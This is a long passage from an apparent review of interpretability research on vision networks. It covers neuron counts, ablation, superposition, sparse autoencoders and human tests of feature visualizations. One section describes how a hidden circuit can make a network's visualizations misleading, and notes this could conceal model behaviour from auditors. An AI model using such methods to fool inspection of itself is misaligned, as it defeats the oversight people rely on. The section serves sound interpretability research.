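Casper's point about untested hypotheses applies to circuits as well as neurons. Layer 3a has 256 neurons and layer 3b has 480, which makes 122,880 possible pairs. Suppose a researcher looked at a small grid of weights for every pair, and one grid in a thousand looked meaningful by chance. About 123 grids would then look meaningful even if none were, which is enough to supply examples for several papers.

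Statisticians handle this problem by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false discovery below 5%, a researcher who searched all 122,880 grids should accept only a pattern that chance would produce less than once in about 2.5 million grids.

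The example shows that one tidy grid picked from the whole layer is weak evidence, but the rate of one in a thousand is invented, so the example doesn't establish that the published circuits are accidents. To estimate the real rate, researchers could mix grids from the trained network with grids of shuffled weights and ask people who don't know which is which to pick out the ones that look meaningful.

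The size of the search matters too. A researcher who first identifies ten curve detectors from their responses to images, then inspects the twenty strongest inputs to each, looks at only 200 grids. At the same invented rate, chance would produce 0.2 tidy grids on average. The curve researchers worked in roughly this order, and they found a whole family of grids that rotate in step. So Casper's objection is much weaker for the curve circuit than for a circuit that rests on a single diagram, such as the car detector with windows above and wheels below.

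Readers of the survey can choose their own examples by clicking on any neuron to see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. The researchers offered this as an unbiased view for anyone worried about cherry-picking, and it does stop them from controlling which neurons a skeptic sees. But for a neuron in 3b, 50 inputs are only about a fifth of the neurons in 3a, so many of the small weights are not shown. Access to the weights also does not replace a count of how many randomly drawn neurons have weights that make sense.

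### Network Dissection's counts

A group at MIT had already started counting interpretable neurons before the Circuits thread began. Its method, Network Dissection, compares the places where a unit fires with the places where people have labelled a concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where it fired most strongly. They then calculated how well the marked area matched each concept:

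IoU = area in both / area in either

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU score exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept with that score.

This threshold is lenient when the unit and the concept cover similar areas. If each covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8 / 192 is about 0.042. It is strict when the unit marks a much smaller area than the concept. A unit that marks only 0.5% of positions cannot score above 0.05 for a concept that fills 10% of them, even if every marked position is correct. A unit with a low score can therefore still be a useful detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, described a unit that scored only 9% for airplanes. Its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, compared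 with 50% for guessing.

In its online results for the method, MIT CSAIL lists 102 of the 256 units (40%) in layer conv5 of a network trained on photographs of places as above the threshold. These units cover 64 different concepts, because several units often match the same one, as with the six that match grass.

People found more units interpretable than that. Zhou and colleagues tested AlexNet using short descriptions that people had written after looking at the image patches that most activated each unit. Other people then judged whether each description was valid. The table shows how many units passed.

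| AlexNet layer | Units | Judged interpretable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% |

Across all five layers, 882 of 1,376 units (64%) passed. This suggests that most units in AlexNet are interpretable, with the highest share in the last of these layers. But the judges saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, and the BERT experiment showed how easily people find a pattern among top examples. The figure therefore probably overstates how many units have one consistent meaning.

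The automated count has the opposite weakness, since a unit that detects something missing from the list of concepts scores badly. The circuits researchers saw this problem when they compared their neuron families with Network Dissection's labels for layer 3b. The method weakly matched units that looked to them like curve or boundary detectors to whole objects, which seemed implausible so early in the network. It labelled neuron 372 a cat detector, but the neuron appeared to them to detect whiskers pointing left.

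*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) interprets the same counts more harshly. Even in ResNet, which the MIT group ranked most interpretable, only a small fraction of units score above 4% for any concept. The threshold and the vocabulary explain some of this, but showing that the remaining units are interpretable would need a different test.

Zhou and colleagues also made the comparison with random directions that was missing from the work on curve detectors. They rotated the representation in the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. When they retrained the later layers, the network was almost as accurate with the rotated units (51.7%) as with the original ones (51.9%).

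The result is good evidence that individual units in this network are special. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, readers found patterns in random directions about as often as in individual neurons. The difference may partly come from the method, because the IoU score covers the whole dataset. In AlexNet, some random mixtures of units, including one for heads, also had very consistent top images, but they scored lower over all the images.

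InceptionV1 does not look like an unusually favourable choice on these measurements. Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by how many different concepts matched units in the last convolutional layer, and InceptionV1 came fourth, behind ResNet, DenseNet and VGG and ahead of AlexNet. The ranking partly reflects layer size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. InceptionV1 may have had one advantage, however, because it predates the widespread use of batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet markedly reduced the number of interpretable units.

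### Whether interpretable neurons matter

A skeptic could grant that many neurons are interpretable and still doubt that they do the important work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave this doubt its main experimental support. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

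If a unit's average activation is 9 for airplanes and 1 for all other classes, its selectivity is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.8. A unit that fires equally for every class scores 0, and one that fires for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time by fixing their activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network became. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for small photographs and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage done by removing it. In the 11-layer network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though this was mostly due to the early layers. In the ResNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching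 for the input that excites a unit most, could be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the finding for overall accuracy but argued that it was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses come to only about 0.1 points, so they barely show in the overall figure. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

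More than half the units in the fifth layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. Selective units also tended to cause larger drops in their worst-affected class. These figures also have a selection problem, since the largest of 365 changes will often look substantial even when each change is partly noise. But the classes with the largest drops usually matched what the unit appeared to detect, which noise would not explain.

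Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. They studied the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, which has 512 units, and tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all the classes hardly changed. Keeping only those twenty and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%.

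The pattern held across all 365 scenes, with an average accuracy of 53.0% after removing the top twenty units for each scene. Units that were important to many scenes also matched human concepts better than units important to one scene or none. In this layer, at least, much of the network's accuracy depended on interpretable units.

These results conflict with a guess in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably make little difference to its recognition of airplanes. The paper bases this guess on the finding that removing a single unit reduced performance on a class by only about 8% on average. But other units can compensate when one is removed, so the loss from removing one unit is a poor guide to the loss from removing many. However, Bau and colleagues chose their twenty units by the damage their removal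 caused, not by their labels, so their experiment does not show what removing the airplane units would do.

Another objection is that removal tests can show only what a trained network uses. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they cannot show whether a network needs selective units to perform well, and earlier results may have conflicted because they relied on removing single units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to discourage class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. In a follow-up, reducing it made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks.

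That conclusion matters more for neurons near the output than for the ones the Circuits thread documented best. Curves appear in photographs of cups, cars and dogs, so a good curve detector would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their results would apply to it. The closest evidence, a 2018 study by Ukita summarized in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggests they would not. Removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed accuracy more than removing units with a weak one. Still, a network that can do without selective neurons could do the same task in a form that is much harder to interpret. The interpretable neurons in InceptionV1 may partly result from how Google trained it.

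### Neurons with several meanings

One of the polysemantic neurons the circuits researchers described responds to photographs of cats and of the fronts of cars. Feature visualization also produces both kinds of image, so the researchers did not think the neuron detects some subtle property the two share. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical combinations of concepts that match the behaviour of neurons in image classifiers. They also found polysemantic neurons, along with many neurons that have an abstract but coherent meaning.

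Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem for analyzing circuits than for cataloguing neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight might exist because one of the first neuron's meanings is evidence for one of the second's, while the other 24 combinations are side effects. Even a researcher who knows every meaning of both neurons cannot tell from the weight alone which combination it exists for.

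The circuits researchers' main explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. They saw InceptionV1 spread a car feature from one layer over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has four neurons and uses a different pair of them for each feature. Four neurons make six pairs, so the layer can store six features. When a feature is present, both its neurons have an activation of 1. A neuron in the next layer reads the feature by adding the two activations and subtracting 1.

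If only the feature in neurons 1 and 2 is present, its reader gets 2 − 1 = 1. The readers of pairs that share one neuron with it get 1 − 1 = 0. The reader of neurons 3 and 4 gets −1, which the network sets to zero. All six readings are correct, even though each neuron belongs to three pairs and therefore responds to three unrelated things. If the features in neurons 1 and 2 and in neurons 3 and 4 appear together, all four neurons fire and all six readers respond, four of them wrongly. The scheme works only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

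If networks spread features across neurons on a large scale, counting interpretable neurons doesn't measure how much of a network is interpretable. A neuron that makes no sense on its own may carry parts of several features that do. Some features may also be impossible to find by surveying neurons. In his 2020 slides, Olah asked whether some stay hidden because they are always small parts of many neurons. *Zoom In* had allowed for this by defining features as directions.

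Researchers could also use superposition as an excuse, since they can blame it for any neuron they can't interpret. The hypothesis helps the circuits programme only if someone can find the hidden directions and show that they are easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions automatically. It learns a large set of directions and tries to rebuild each of a layer's activations from only a few of them. If x is the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

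x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant list. Training typically minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, taking the length of each direction into account. The number λ sets the balance between them. A higher λ leaves fewer or weaker features active but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate.

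The penalty encourages the autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that are active together. In the four-neuron network, suppose the first two neurons have activations of 3 and the others have activations of 0. The autoencoder could describe this with two directions of length 1, one for each neuron, with a total strength of 3 + 3 = 6. It could also use a single direction of length 1 that points equally along both neurons, with a strength of about 4.24. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, so the penalty favours the single direction. The objective does not reward directions for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that the directions that give a short description will also be meaningful, but they have to check whether they are.

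Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network where the circuits work began. She trained autoencoders with two to eight times as many directions as inputs on the five layers in the early-vision survey. Each training set included activations from ten positions in every ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled strong activations more often to save computation. In layers 3a and 3b, she analysed only one of the parallel branches, which in 3b was the one where the curve detectors are concentrated.

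Gorton then tested the learned features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the circuits researchers had tested neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. This is more convincing than a freely chosen example. The gaps were known in advance, and under the theory of superposition the missing detectors might exist as combinations of neurons, but Gorton could easily have found none.

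Other features came from neurons that had been hard to interpret. One was neuron 44 of the second layer, which the survey had failed to categorize. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrasts and edges. It also split a neuron in 3b, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

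Gorton's most detailed case was a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. In those, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger.

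That fits her explanation, but it also means the answer depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. If different values of λ divide a neuron differently, researchers need a criterion besides the tidiness of the result to decide which division reflects what the network does. They could, for example, change each proposed feature and measure the effect on later layers.

Gorton took more care over selection than most of the early work. To avoid the illusion found in BERT, she drew images at random from ten levels of activation for each feature instead of relying on the images that activated it most strongly. But she chose the features themselves as illustrations, including one for each of the five layers. She called the paper a "very early report" and wrote that its examples seemed to reflect a general trend, a claim she did not try to defend systematically. Her results show that some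 uninterpretable neurons contain interpretable features, but not what share of features are interpretable or how much of the network's behaviour those features explain.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended this work to the middle layers, 4a to 4e, which the original survey did not cover. He used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. This also reduces the number of "dead" features, which never become active and which ordinary autoencoders often learn in large numbers. He trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations, taken from the ten strongest positions in each image.

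He asked whether the parallel branches in these layers specialize in different kinds of feature. In the branch with five-by-five windows, he found features for complex shapes in 4a, animals in particular poses or positions in 4b, a mixture of poses and general animal features in 4c, and particular species in 4d and 4e. He also traced a circuit from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b to one for animal faces in 4c, and from there to features for dogs' white fur and legs in 4d. The separate pathways for opposite directions resemble those in the dog-head circuit that the original group had traced through neurons.

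The features in these layers remained hard to interpret. Bozoukov wrote that their visualizations tend to be very abstract, and he relied on photographs to make sense of them. Like Gorton, he presented examples of a trend rather than a full catalogue of features. He suggested that the next step towards understanding the whole network was automated interpretation, together with a way to view all the features at once.

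## What happened when people were tested on randomly chosen neurons?

Someone who understands what a neuron detects should be able to predict which of two new pictures will excite it more. Starting in 2020, researchers based mainly at the University of Tübingen in Germany tested whether people could do this, using a format borrowed from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli.

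In each trial, a participant looks at reference images meant to explain a neuron. These are either feature visualizations or photographs the neuron responds to strongly, sometimes shown next to images it responds to least. The participant then sees two new photographs, called query images, and picks the one they think activates the neuron more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Choosing the neurons at random answers the criticism that examples are hand-picked, because researchers can't show participants only the clear ones. If only a small minority of neurons were interpretable, participants couldn't predict most of the sample, and their average score would be close to 50%.

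### Photographs against feature visualizations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on neurons inside a network rather than its final output. They used InceptionV1 with the same trained weights as the circuits researchers, and made their visualizations with the method from the 2017 article.

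The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 neurons. The team drew 36 of these at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of nine layers, and picked the other nine by hand because they looked easy to interpret. A second experiment tested 23 people, 13 of whom had no expertise, on 80 randomly drawn neurons and varied how many reference images it showed them.

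| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy with feature visualizations | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strongest | 65% | 73% |

Without any reference images, participants scored close to chance. Feature visualizations therefore helped people a lot, but ordinary photographs helped them more. In the first experiment, people's correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants.

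Part of each score comes from lucky guesses. If participants either recognize the right answer or guess, an accuracy of 82% means that they recognized it in 64% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 36%. By the same calculation, they recognized the right answer in 84% of trials with photographs in the first experiment.

The nine hand-picked neurons allowed a direct test of cherry-picking. People did slightly better on them than on the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of reference image. Borowski and colleagues concluded that selection was a minor issue. That conclusion is a little too confident, because an experiment with ten participants and nine chosen neurons, all from the same type of branch, could easily have missed a moderate difference. But people scored far above chance on the random neurons, which is hard to explain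 if the published neurons were rare exceptions.

The draw was random within each branch and layer, which gave neurons in small layers extra weight. A neuron in 3a, for example, was on average almost twice as likely to be drawn as one in the larger layer 3b. An average over all of InceptionV1's neurons would give more weight to the large, deep layers and could differ.

### What a correct answer requires

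The test is easier than it may sound. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so they chose two query images from a set of 50,000 photographs, one among those that activated the neuron most and one among those that activated it least. A vague idea of what the neuron responds to is often enough to tell such a pair apart.

A polysemantic neuron can also score well. For the neuron that responds to cats and car fronts, the nine strongest photographs will probably show some of each. A participant who sees a cat among the query images can match it to the cats without knowing why the cars are there. For the same reason, a random mixture of neurons could score well if its strongest photographs had something in common, as the strongest sentences for random directions did in BERT. A high score shows that people can predict a neuron's strongest responses, but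 not that the neuron has a single meaning or is a natural unit of the network.

Participants' impressions were less favourable than their scores. Before the first experiment, they rated how well the visualizations of three hand-picked neurons explained photographs that activate those neurons, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to zero. When the researchers looked at the hardest neurons, they found reference images with little in common, or features that matched no human concept. They said they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. Some people may have matched a colour or texture that they could not have put into words.

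The test also reduces a neuron's response to one number per photograph, its average activation over all positions. This favours pictures that contain a feature in many places over pictures with one perfect example of it. The work on curve detectors instead looked at responses to small crops of an image. The test doesn't involve weights, so it can support or undermine the claim that features are understandable, but not the claim that researchers can read an algorithm from the connections between features.

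### The case for optimized images

The circuits researchers had never offered feature visualizations as a replacement for photographs, although Borowski's result looks like an argument for dropping visualizations and showing people photographs instead. *Feature Visualization* argued that optimization separates causes from correlates, but it also said that photographs show the whole range of a neuron's activations and the variety of things that excite it, while optimization typically produces one extreme example.

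The article used each kind of evidence to correct the other. The first visualization of one neuron in layer 4a showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated more varied images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

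The article also described a trade-off that later studies ran into. Without constraints, optimization produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints to make the images more natural, but strong constraints bring back the misleading correlations found in photographs. Weak constraints avoid those correlations but produce images that have less to do with how people use the network.

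This defence exposes a gap in the 2020 test, because correlations help people choose between two whole photographs. A participant who mistakes a snout detector for a dog-head detector still gets the answer right, because the correct query image will show both. Borowski and colleagues considered a related complaint, that photographs have an unfair advantage when the queries are photographs too. They replied that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable for predicting responses to ordinary photographs, but predicting responses to images that lack the usual accompaniments, such as a snout without a head, requires a different test.

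### Hiding part of the picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test of what people learn from feature visualizations in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels blanked out. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the neuron's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who had learned from a visualization that the neuron detects snouts should choose the copy with the visible snout, while someone who knew only that it responds to dogs would have to guess.

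The experiment used 18 neurons from InceptionV1, one from each of two branches in each of nine layers. The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the authors, who served as experts. Four groups of 50 workers each saw a different kind of reference image: feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no reference images.

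Workers who saw no reference images got 60% right. Those who saw feature visualizations got about 67%, and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The two experts, who had designed the task, scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

The 60% baseline shows that people can often tell which part of a photograph matters without knowing anything about the neuron. The simple rule of always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast. If participants either recognize the answer from the visualizations or fall back on a strategy that works 60% of the time, a score of 67% means that they recognized the answer in about 18% of trials.

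This experiment is stronger evidence against feature visualization than the 2020 study because it tests the advantage that defenders claimed for the method. The mixed condition also tests the advice to use both kinds of image together, which worked no better than using either kind alone. However, the experiment covered few neurons, and its squares were large. One square may cover an eye, a snout and some fur at once, and then knowing the neuron's feature precisely is little help. Scores also varied widely between neurons. People scored clearly below chance on one neuron, at or slightly above chance on most, and well on a few, including one that appeared to respond to yellow and black. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

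In his 2023 critique, Casper pointed out that the 2017 article checks its visualizations against photographs. He asked why researchers should not simply use the photographs, since people in Borowski's earlier study did better with them. A reader answered with the argument about causes and correlates. Casper accepted that visualizations can add something to photographs, and said he had never heard anyone claim that they are simply better. But he maintained that a rigorous evaluation on tasks would have made a much stronger case than intuition did.

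The 2021 experiment had already done this kind of evaluation and found no added value. The remaining argument for visualizations is that they suggest hypotheses researchers can test in other ways, as with the dog-fur neuron. Neither experiment measured this, since participants never had to form a hypothesis or design a follow-up test. The evidence for the curve detectors also doesn't depend on the results of these experiments, because most of it comes from other methods.

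### Nine networks

Both experiments tested only InceptionV1, which the circuits researchers had chosen themselves. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, with eight other networks. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. Two of the eight had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. There was reason to expect greater scale to make networks easier to interpret. Networks with more neurons might rely less on superposition, and earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

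The team drew 84 neurons at random from each network and again asked people to choose between two whole photographs. At least 63 crowd workers per network passed the attention checks, so that 30 people judged each neuron. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 met all the quality criteria.

People scored around 80% for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did worse. Most differences between networks were small and not statistically significant. People scored higher with photographs than with feature visualizations in every network where the team tested both. The team made no visualizations for the transformers because it knew of no generally accepted method.

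With visualizations, the only network to stand out besides GoogLeNet was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. It scored significantly higher than the rest. GoogLeNet may have done well partly because researchers had developed feature visualization largely on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network but could not revisit every design choice. GoogLeNet also did well in the comparison with photographs, which avoids this problem.

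These results support both sides of the dispute over selection. Random neurons in other networks are also fairly predictable, so GoogLeNet was not the only network where the circuits researchers' approach could work. But later networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, so researchers could not count on progress in computer vision to make their work easier.

A neuron's depth also did little to predict its score in most of the networks, though later layers did better in the two trained on 400 million images. These results do not contradict Olah's estimate that his group had much better coverage of InceptionV1's early layers, because picking the right photograph takes much less knowledge than explaining what a neuron does and how its inputs produce the response.

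### When the pictures are less extreme

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on extreme query images. They repeated the test on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the larger collection, using query images from less extreme parts of each neuron's range. At the medium level, the preferred image came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the neuron more than about 99% of photographs did. The two harder levels used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

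Accuracy fell sharply at the medium level. With feature visualizations, it dropped almost to chance, and the team did not test them at the harder levels. With photographs, it kept falling as the images became less extreme. Neurons that were easy to predict at first did not necessarily stay easy.

A neuron could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another, in which case the reference images would be irrelevant to the harder queries. To check for this, the team looked at the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak with a gradual tail and no sign of separate groups. This makes the possibility less likely but does not rule it out, since two kinds of image can overlap in one smooth distribution.

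These results are better evidence of the limits of understanding than the 80% average, because a neuron's activation is usually far below its maximum. However, participants always saw references from the top of the range, so the harder test measures how far people can extrapolate from the strongest examples. They might do better with references sampled from every level of activation, like those the circuits researchers used to study 3b:379. The team did not run the harder levels on GoogLeNet, so the size of the drop there is unknown.

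The researchers estimated that testing every neuron this way in GoogLeNet alone, roughly 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could build an automated version of the test.

### Visualizations that mislead

Low scores might only mean that people are bad at reading feature visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for faults in the images themselves. They first built networks whose visualizations were unrelated to how the networks' neurons respond to photographs.

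The main construction adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose one output neuron responds to feathers and another to donuts. An added classifier detects whether the network's input is a photograph or an optimized image, which is easy because optimized images look artificial throughout the optimization. The circuit then passes on only the feather signal for photographs and only the donut signal for optimized images. A new neuron that receives this signal responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut.

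The researchers did this for the whole output layer and could make its neurons display each other's images or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 neurons of one layer produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something about its model from an outside auditor.

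Geirhos and colleagues also examined the normal InceptionV1 network. They reasoned that if a visualization of an output neuron explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they compared the activations caused by a visualization with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

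The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a visualization of a cat neuron had no more in common with photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas did. It rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The measurement is a serious warning, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. It compares all the activations in a layer, and the unusual colours and textures of optimized images could change most of them without changing the few that matter for recognizing cats. The researchers accept that low-level features may differ, but they expected activations to be similar in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They tested only output neurons, because each one's correct meaning is known in advance. A curve detector in 3b has only a few layers below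 it, so its visualization might not fail in the same way.

### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues then proved that better images cannot fully solve the problem if they show only what activates a neuron most or least. They asked whether someone who knows a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, can work out its response to any other image.

Consider two hypothetical neurons that respond only to brightness. Each has an activation of 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, and its activation never falls as the image gets brighter. The first stays at 0 until the image is almost white, while the second jumps to 1 as soon as the image is slightly brighter than black. A medium grey image therefore gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A person who knows only the responses to black and white can do no better than guess 0.5 for the grey image,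 which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases.

The theorem generalizes this example. Write f for a neuron's response and D for any rule that turns the extreme images and their values into predictions. Guessing the midpoint always keeps the error to at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

For every prediction rule and every neuron f, there is another neuron with the same extremes for which the rule's worst error is at least as large as the midpoint guess's. No rule can therefore guarantee better predictions than that guess. A second theorem shows that the extremes are not even enough to guarantee correctly telling whether a given image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These results hold even if f is known to be a neural network, to have been trained in the usual way, or to never decrease as its inputs grow. The extremes are enough only under very strong assumptions, for example that the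 response is a straight line in a single variable.

The theorem shows that a visualization is not sufficient evidence on its own, because misleading neurons must exist mathematically. They need not be common in trained networks, though, and people in the experiments did predict activations better than chance. The theorem's reasoning also applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most and least, since a few extreme points reveal little about the rest of an arbitrary function.

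Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They agree with Olah, a circuits researcher, that it should be combined with photographs. Doing so would expose the manipulation of their donut neuron, because the photographs that activate it most strongly show feathers. They add that the combination may not be safe against a determined opponent, because others have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a neuron most strongly.

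### Newer images and better tests

Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve both the visualizations and the experiments. *VITAL* (2025) makes optimized images more like natural ones by matching the distribution of activations that natural images produce. Its 58 participants judged how well a visualization fitted a given word, compared visualizations of inner neurons with photographs that activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. They found the new images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. However, an image can do well in the comparison with photographs by reproducing their irrelevant details. Asking people for their own descriptions is a better test of whether they learn anything, because it gives them no hint of the answer.

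*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study that used the test with hidden squares to evaluate MACO, another newer visualization method. The study found no significant difference between the 2017 method and the control condition, which fits the small effect in the original experiment. ViT was significantly harder to interpret than the older ResNet50 and VGG16 networks. The study tested neurons from the output layer, so it provides little evidence about the intermediate neurons that make up circuits. The thesis suggests repeating the study with meaningful combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

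*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises two main objections to the earlier comparisons between networks, one of which is that they rely on single neurons, many of them polysemantic. It adds that in an automated version of the test, the differences between networks come mainly from a few very uninterpretable neurons, which it links to superposition.

Its other objection is that participants can find the answer by elimination, more easily in some networks than in others. Someone who doesn't know what a neuron detects may still notice that one query image resembles the photographs that activate it least, and choose the other. Three of Borowski's participants said those photographs were important to their decisions. The true chance level may therefore be above 50% and differ between networks, which would distort a ranking as close as the one from 2023. This problem matters less for the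 gap between photographs and feature visualizations, because both conditions used the same network and the same kind of query.

A test without a forced choice avoids the problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for vision, 21 people looked at five images that strongly activate a feature and described what it responds to. They then predicted how strongly it would respond in each of 16 patches of ten more images, five of which were random. This requires much more than picking one of two photographs, and it tests learned directions instead of neurons. But the researchers tested only two features, tree branches and bodies of water, and chose both from among the most active ones. They also discarded responses from people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", although such answers may mean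 that a feature is hard to interpret.

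## Could analysis by hand extend beyond one small model?

People can quickly pick out a photograph that excites a neuron, but explaining how the network computes the neuron's response takes much longer. Critics doubt that people could ever do enough of this analysis to understand a large network.

### How much work it took

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" had convinced them that the typical neuron or direction is understandable. The phrase is vague, but if it means 3,000 hours, they spent an average of about an hour on each of the roughly 3,000 neurons that Olah estimated the group understood quite well.

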